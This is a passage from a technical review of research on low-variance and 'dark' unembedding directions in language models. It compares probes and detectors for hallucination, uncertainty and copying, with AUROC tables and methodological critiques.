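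| News summaries (CNN/DM) | Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| | Llama-2-13B | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| | Llama-2-13B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

DarkLens beats MaxProb in every setting. It loses only to LN-Entropy, which also uses output probabilities, on news summaries with Llama-2-7B and on one-sentence summaries with Mistral-7B. Most of its leads over the best rival are 0.01 or 0.02, smaller than the typical variation between test splits. Its clearest win is on Gemma-3-4B.

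The dark-norm ratio alone scores 0.77 with Mistral-7B on question answering and 0.71 with Qwen3-8B on one-sentence summaries, the same as the full detector. With Llama-3.1-8B, where the interventions also had weaker effects, the ratio alone scores 0.61, and adding it to the MLP term does not improve on that term's score of 0.65.

Unlike HARP, another detector based on this subspace, DarkLens trains no probe, but it needs labelled examples for choosing the layer, the number of dark directions, the weight β and the number of MLPs. For a 32-layer model, this search covers over 120,000 combinations. The test data were separate, so the search does not inflate the scores, but a baseline such as perplexity has no comparable settings to tune.

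Replacing the dark subspace with 64 middle or random directions reduced detection to near chance. The choice of directions therefore matters, but this result does not show that the dark directions work because the output layer barely reads them. A random subspace captures a little of every feature, so the share of an activation's length that lies in it should carry little information about any one feature. A harder test would use the 64 directions with the highest variance.

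### Sink alone, or context too

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Both found that swapping the dark components of later tokens usually has little effect on the average loss over ordinary text. Cancedda measured only that loss, which could easily stay almost the same even if these components play a role in copying. If 1% of tokens depend on copying and the loss on each rises by 3 nats, the average rises by just 0.03 nats. Cancedda also changed one layer at a time, while Kuleshova and colleagues changed four in a row, so later layers had more opportunity to compensate in Cancedda's experiments.

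The choice of model also matters, since the same method had very different effects on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has run the copying experiment on LLaMA 2, so it is unclear how it would affect Cancedda's models. The dark-norm ratio detects unsupported answers in Llama-2-7B, with an AUROC of 0.72 on question answering, but this correlation doesn't show that the model uses the subspace to read its context.

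Secondary sinks could explain part of the difference. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models turn uninformative tokens, such as line breaks and digits, into secondary sinks in their middle layers. These tokens' hidden states become very long and point almost the same way as the first token's. Qwen3-8B had 829 secondary sinks in 500 long mathematical texts, all arising at layer 16, and Llama-3.1-8B had none. Leaving only the first token untouched would not protect these sinks in Qwen. But copying in Qwen also collapsed when the swap covered only layers before layer 16, so secondary sinks cannot be the whole explanation.

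Cancedda noticed that tokens other than the first also attract attention from many later tokens in LLaMA 2 13B. From about layer 13, their dark components are unusually large but point in almost unrelated directions to the first token's dark component. These tokens are not secondary sinks by Wong and colleagues' criterion, a cosine similarity above 0.95. They may instead carry content needed at later positions, in which case the dark subspace would be helping attention heads to find them.

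The sink and context accounts could also describe the same mechanism. How much a head attends to the first token depends on that token's key and on the current token's query. Kuleshova and colleagues protected the key but not the query. A copying head may attend to the sink until its query matches something earlier in the text, and a wrong dark component in the current token could keep its attention on the sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the sink's strength in middle and late layers varies with the prompt. Recording where the copying heads attend during a dark swap would test this idea.

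So far, the evidence that dark components help with copying is strong in Qwen3-8B and moderate in Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence that they carry the content of the passage, rather than signals that direct attention, is weaker. Their role in the middle layers differs from that of the last-layer entropy neurons, which Tighidet and colleagues found to suppress copying.

### Dark directions are often large

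None of these experiments shows that low-variance directions matter, because the dark subspace can have high variance. The first token's dark component is among the longest vectors in the network, and a single token of that length can dominate a PCA. If the sample includes first tokens, the top principal component of LLaMA 2's middle layers should therefore lie mostly in the dark subspace.

Later tokens also have large dark components. Kuleshova and colleagues found that, in the final layer, the dark component's length averages 58% of the hidden state's length in Llama-3.1-8B and 77% in Qwen3-8B. It still accounts for 25% of the logit vector's length in Llama and 11% in Qwen, which explains why disturbing it in the last layers damages predictions directly.

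Xu measured variance near the end of the network, at the 128th token so that first tokens could not distort the result. The darkest 5% of directions held roughly 8% to 33% of the variance, or 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a related pattern in a sparse autoencoder trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. Fewer than 1% of the autoencoder's learned directions align with the ten darkest directions of the unembedding, but that small group makes up 40% of the learned directions active on more than a tenth of tokens.

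The dark subspace probably contains both high-variance and low-variance directions, and the copying results could come entirely from the high-variance ones. Researchers could test this by ranking the 205 dark directions by their variance over later tokens and swapping only those with the lowest variance.

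## Probes that look for uncertainty and correctness in weak directions

A probe can show whether a weak direction holds information about uncertainty, even if nobody knows what the model does with that direction. Researchers have probed low-variance directions and directions that barely affect the logits through the unembedding. The results depend heavily on what the probe predicts and which baseline the researchers compare it with.

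### Entropy, correctness and unfamiliarity

People use "uncertainty" for at least three targets. The first is the entropy of the next token, which is high after "The weather today is" because many continuations are reasonable. The second is correctness, or whether the answer is true. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 95% as the capital of Australia has low entropy but is wrong. The third is unfamiliarity, or how much an input differs from the training data. A model can still answer an unfamiliar question correctly.

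The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state, and the entropy is a function of those probabilities. A probe that predicts the entropy from the same state therefore cannot do better than calculating it from the output. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, which is that reading the output probabilities is enough for any target that is a function of them. Correctness is not such a function, because a model can give identical probabilities on two questions and be right on only one. Hidden states could therefore add information about correctness, but experiments have to show whether they do.

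### Unfamiliar images

The clearest case of useful low-variance directions comes from an image classifier. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) studied a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They ran PCA on its 512 final features and asked which components identify the class and which reveal that an image, in this case of a house number, belongs to none of the ten.

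The anomaly score was the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = Σ_k y_k²/λ_k,

where y_k is the image's coordinate along component k, measured from the mean, and λ_k is the variance of familiar images along it. Dividing by λ_k measures each coordinate in units of its own standard deviation, so small components count as much as large ones. The popular version measures the distance to the nearest class mean. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried a simpler version that ignores classes and measures the distance to the overall mean.

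| Components | Classification accuracy | Anomaly AUROC, overall mean | Anomaly AUROC, nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 94.1% | not reported | 0.881 |
| 10–512 | 20.5% | 0.939 | 0.941 |
| All | 94.1% | 0.939 | 0.939 |

The small components barely help to name the class, where guessing gives 10%, but they detect house numbers as well as the full set does. (The components in the last column come from a separate PCA, which Kamoi and Kobayashi ran after subtracting the class means.)

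The comparison is uneven, however, because it sets 503 small components against 9 large ones. Suppose unfamiliar images have a 10% larger standard deviation along every direction, and the directions are independent and Gaussian. Over k directions, D² has a mean of k and a standard deviation of √(2k) for familiar images, and a mean of 1.21k for unfamiliar ones. The gap between the means is 0.4 standard deviations for 9 directions and 3.3 for 503. The small components could therefore do better just because there are more of them. Plain Euclidean distance, which uses all 512 features but gives the large components most of the weight, reached only 0.893, and this is better evidence that the scale of the small components matters.

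The distance also improved detection when combined with the classifier's own confidence. A harder test used a 100-class network and kinds of unfamiliar image that were not used to tune the detectors. On one image collection, ODIN, a score based on the output probabilities, reached 0.682, the distance to the overall mean reached 0.741, and the two together reached 0.863. This distance covered all components at several layers, so the gain doesn't show how much the small ones contributed.

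These results may not carry over to language models. A ten-class prediction depends only on differences between logits, so the classifier's last layer needs to use just nine directions. Training spreads the classes out along those nine, but nothing in training pushes them apart along the others, so the low-variance directions are roughly the ones with little effect on the output. A language model has tens of thousands of output tokens, and its unembedding uses nearly every direction to some extent. This leaves far less room for signs of an unfamiliar input that don't affect the prediction.

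### HARP

In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of wrong answers in the dark subspace, the 5% of directions that have the least effect on the unembedding's output. They call it the reasoning subspace because they hypothesise that it encodes the model's intermediate reasoning, while the other 95% of directions encode the wording of the answer.

Hu and colleagues' detector takes the last layer's hidden state for each token, projects it onto the dark subspace, and passes the result to a small neural network with 1,024 hidden units. The network scores each token between 0 and 1, and the highest score becomes the score of the whole answer. They trained the detector on answers labelled right or wrong. The table gives AUROCs for four question-answering datasets.

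| Model | Dataset | HARP | Perplexity | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | NQ Open | 0.840 | 0.765 | 0.789 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.881 | 0.644 | 0.639 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.928 | 0.831 | 0.853 |
| | TyDiQA | 0.884 | 0.305 | 0.748 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ Open | 0.894 | 0.503 | 0.627 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.885 | 0.714 | 0.706 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.929 | 0.763 | 0.762 |
| | TyDiQA | 0.866 | 0.534 | 0.824 |

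HARP outperforms the six other methods in every comparison, often by a wide margin. But it was trained on labelled answers, and the others were not. Five of them are formulas applied to the model's probabilities, hidden states or sampled answers, and the sixth, HaloScope, learns from unlabelled answers. The margins therefore reflect both the dark subspace and the labels.

Two ablations kept the trained network and changed its input. The AUROC was 0.840 to 0.894 with the dark singular vectors of the unembedding. It fell to between 0.595 and 0.758 with the same number of randomly chosen singular vectors, and to between 0.629 and 0.735 with the same number of features from the unprojected hidden state. This is good evidence that the dark subspace is a better place to look than other subspaces of its size. It isn't evidence that the rest of the hidden state lacks the information, because no ablation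 gave the whole state to an equally well-tuned network.

Scale may also explain part of the ablation result. The dark directions in Qwen hold several times their proportional share of the hidden state's squared length, so randomly chosen singular vectors would usually supply smaller inputs. A network learns more slowly from small inputs, and Hu and colleagues do not mention rescaling them.

The test set is also a problem, because most of its wrong answers may come from questions that the model could not answer at all. The researchers generated ten answers to each question and called the question "known" if at least one was right. They trained on 75% of the known questions and tested on the other 25% together with all the unknown ones, which the model almost always gets wrong.

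Suppose a test contains 150 known questions, of which the model answers 120 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and 400 unknown questions, all of which it answers incorrectly. A detector that recognised unknown questions perfectly, but could only guess whether an answer to a known question was right, would have an AUROC of (400 + 30 × 0.5)/430 = 0.965. Recognising unknown questions is useful, but it is easier than checking individual answers.

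A HARP detector trained on TriviaQA worked almost as well on NQ Open as one trained on NQ Open itself, so it had not simply memorised its training questions. DarkLens, which needs no trained network, also beat output probabilities, but by a smaller margin.

### Redundancy

Even a perfect test of the dark subspace alone would not show whether it adds information beyond the rest of the hidden state. Suppose a large coordinate A separates right from wrong answers by 1.5 standard deviations. The table shows three possibilities for what a small coordinate B contributes, with Gaussian noise.

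| What B contains | AUROC of A | AUROC of B | AUROC of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of A, divided by 100 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| A separate signal of the same quality, with its own noise | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Only the noise in A, divided by 100 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

On its own, B looks equally good in the first two rows, but in the first it adds nothing to A. In the third row B looks useless on its own, yet subtracting 100B from A removes all the noise. We therefore can't measure what B adds from its score alone, and have to compare A with A and B together.

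The choice of baseline matters just as much when the comparison is with the output, because the probability of the top token reduces the logits to a single number. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?" and trained probes on the first output token. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed things that affect the answer, such as whether the image was blurred. Larger sets of top logits also revealed the sphere's material and size, which the question had not mentioned.

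In principle, the full set of logits contains nearly everything in the final hidden state. The unembedding usually has no singular value of exactly zero, so one could invert it and recover the normalised state, including its dark component. The output therefore still contains the information in the last layer's dark subspace, but only faintly. Saying that a probe "adds information to the output" means that it adds information to a particular summary of the output.

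### Testing the weakly read tail

Liang and colleagues ran the kind of test that HARP lacked. They gave three models 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and trained probes on nested sets of features to predict which answers were wrong. The first set measured how much 20 sampled answers differed in meaning. The second added ten statistics of the token probabilities, and the third added a hidden state from layer 17, so any improvement from the second set to the third comes from the hidden state. The table shows the AUROC before and after adding it.

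| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.884 → 0.908 | 0.929 → 0.965 | 0.803 → 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.893 → 0.897 | 0.906 → 0.912 | 0.800 → 0.797 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.894 → 0.899 | 0.899 → 0.907 | 0.773 → 0.774 |

The hidden state helps noticeably in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mostly by identifying confident errors, and hardly at all in the other two models. The baseline, which is trained on features of the output and sampled answers, is also much stronger than HARP's. On TriviaQA with the same Qwen model, it reaches 0.884, compared with 0.831 for perplexity in HARP's table. The test sets differ, but HARP's lead could be much smaller against a trained baseline than against perplexity.

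None of these gains comes from low-variance directions, because the researchers kept only the hidden states' top principal components before training the probes (128 of 3,584 in the Qwen models and 512 of 4,096 in Llama). They chose these numbers by validation, so discarding the other components evidently did little harm to probes trained on this much data.

In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues studied directions that the unembedding weights only weakly. They kept the fewest top singular directions that account for 99% of the sum of the unembedding's squared singular values, and called the rest the tail.

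| Model | Directions in the tail | Share of directions | Tail's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 145 of 3,584 | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 140 of 3,584 | 3.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 134 of 4,096 | 3.3% | 4.4% |

A probe on the tail alone predicted correctness well. But a probe on the whole hidden state was barely better than one on the top directions, so the tail's information about correctness was almost entirely redundant. This matches the first row of the example with A and B.

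The result is compatible with HARP's, because HARP compared 5% of the directions with other sets of the same size, whereas Liang and colleagues compared all the directions with about 96% of them. A signal can be easy to read from the small dark subspace and also be available elsewhere. If a network's hidden states hold much duplicated information, almost any 4% of the directions might be redundant given the rest. Repeating the test with random sets of the same size would show whether the tail is unusual.

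The finding rules out a large unique contribution in this setting, but the test could also miss a small benefit. With 3,000 questions and about 3,400 top directions, a probe has more weights to estimate than examples to learn from. Adding 145 directions increases the estimation error, which may cancel a modest gain in information.

### Where labels fall in the variance ranking

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much variance lies along a probe's direction, whereas HARP and the tail experiment did not rank directions by variance. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state to tell them apart. The probe's target was the truth of a statement in the input, not the truth of the model's own answer.

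| Statements | Example | Share of variance at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Comparing two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| Counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
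| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Three arithmetic operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

The average direction in a 4,096-dimensional space holds 0.024% of the variance. Even the smallest share in the table is 20 times that, so none of these directions is low-variance. The share also does not track how well the probe works. The probe separates true from false single-operation sums well at this layer, although the share of variance along its direction is only a seventeenth of the share for single facts.

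Truth was also one of the few things that varied among the statements, since half were true and half false, and nearly all those within each task had the same form. In ordinary text, topic, grammar and position vary too, so the same direction would probably account for a much smaller share of the variance.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*. They scored each question by projecting its hidden state onto the difference between the average hidden states of rhetorical and ordinary questions. Keeping only the top 64 principal components changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

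The other components could contain information about rhetorical questions that this probe missed, because a difference-of-means probe is almost unable to use them. If δ_k is the difference between the two class averages along component k, the component contributes δ_k·y_k to the score. With two equally common classes, the variance λ_k includes the variance between the class averages, (δ_k/2)². So δ_k is at most 2√λ_k in size, and the contribution has a standard deviation of at most 2λ_k. If one component has a ten-thousandth of another's variance, the limit on its contribution is also a ten-thousandth as large, however cleanly it separates the classes. This is why a difference of means missed a nearly perfect low-variance signal in the earlier two-class example. Yao and colleagues also trained two kinds of linear classifier that could make better use of low-variance components, but they report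 the comparison with the full space only for the difference of means.

### Penalties and scaling

Trained probes have a milder form of the same bias. Researchers usually add an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to stop a probe from fitting noise. To have the same effect on the score, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs a weight 100 times as large as a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, so it adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty.

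For linear regression on principal components, the effect has a simple formula. The penalty multiplies the coefficient of component k by

λ_k/(λ_k + α),

where α is the strength of the penalty divided by the number of examples. The table takes α = 0.1.

| Variance of the component | Coefficient kept, original scale | Coefficient kept, every component rescaled to variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 90.9% |
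| 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 90.9% |

On the original scale, the probe loses most of the information it could get from the smallest component. The truth probes above had the same bias, since Poulis and colleagues centred the hidden states without rescaling them and penalised the weights. Directions with less variance may separate true from false statements equally well but have little influence on the probe.

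Many researchers standardise the hidden states first, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This removes the bias between coordinates but not between directions that mix them. The first example covariance matrix, [5 3; 3 5], had principal components with variances 8 and 2. Standardising gives [1 0.6; 0.6 1], whose components have variances 1.6 and 0.4, so the large one still has four times the variance of the small one. Removing the bias completely requires rescaling the principal components to equal variance, which also amplifies the noise in the smallest ones.

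Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) show in *Grounding Probes* how much the penalty can change a conclusion. An "observer" model reads a passage, a question and another model's response, and a linear probe on the observer's hidden states predicts whether the passage supports the response. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the response and standardised each coordinate. They trained on 15,090 responses and tested on 2,700, using four observers with 2,048 to 5,120 dimensions.

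| Input to the probe | Penalty | Test AUROC across the four observers |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | default | 0.786–0.851 |
| Top 512 components | default | 0.879–0.894 |
| Top 1,024 components | default | 0.874–0.892 |
| All dimensions | tuned | 0.886–0.900 |

When the researchers chose the strength of the penalty on the training data, the probe on all dimensions beat the 512-component probe in every observer, by 0.006 to 0.010. With the default penalty, it had separated its training examples almost perfectly but done worse than the 512-component probe on new ones. Tuning made little difference to the 512-component probe, so the gain probably comes from the smaller components, which that probe leaves out.

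This is the most direct evidence here that components far down the variance ranking add information to those at the top. The gain is small but consistent, and all four confidence intervals exclude zero. The result applies to averaged, standardised hidden states, and to support from a passage rather than factual correctness. It also doesn't show which of the thousands of components below the top 512 matter, and the gain could come mostly from the highest-ranked of these.

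### Spectra of several answers

Some uncertainty scores use singular values but don't involve low-variance directions of the residual stream. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, sample ten answers to the same question and take the last token's hidden state from the middle layer for each. They put the ten vectors in a matrix and compute the entropy of its singular values, using each value's share of their sum rather than shares of the variance. The effective rank is e raised to the power of this entropy. It ranges from 1, if all the vectors point the same way, to 10, if they are perpendicular and equally long. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the singular values are proportional to √1.9 and √0.1, and the effective rank is about 1.6.

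A small singular value in this matrix means that the sampled answers to this one question differ little along some direction, though answers to different questions may differ greatly along it. The effective rank measures disagreement between answers, much like semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. On four datasets, the effective rank has an average AUROC of 0.764 in Llama-2-7B, 0.755 in Llama-2-13B and 0.777 in Mistral-7B, close to the 0.759, 0.750 and 0.774 for semantic entropy.

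### Decodable and used

The results of Fedzechkina and colleagues illustrate the difference between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. Probes decoded the colours, sizes and materials of background objects from hidden states almost perfectly, although the task only required the model to detect whether some other object was present.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer model directly whether the response contained anything unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The AUROCs were 0.418 to 0.728, far below the 0.879 to 0.894 of the probes on the same models. The models' hidden states evidently contained information that their answers did not reflect. However, the researchers tried only one prompt, and a better one might have elicited more of this information.

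Researchers changed the activations of entropy neurons and saw the model's confidence change, which is evidence that the model uses them. The probe studies of weak directions provide almost no comparable evidence. A suitable experiment would remove the component that a probe reads and check whether the model becomes worse at expressing doubt when it is wrong.

In a small demonstration of this kind, Hu and colleagues asked a Qwen model for the capital of Epsilon, a place they had made up, and it suggested "Kaiyuan". When they removed the 8 darkest directions at layer 22 or 23, the model replied that it did not have enough context to answer. With 32 directions removed at layer 22, it answered, "I'm sorry for any misunderstanding earlier." If the 8 directions encoded the model's uncertainty, removing them should have made it less likely to say that it didn't know. However, the demonstration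 covers only one question and doesn't test the removal of other directions for comparison, and general disruption could also explain the change.
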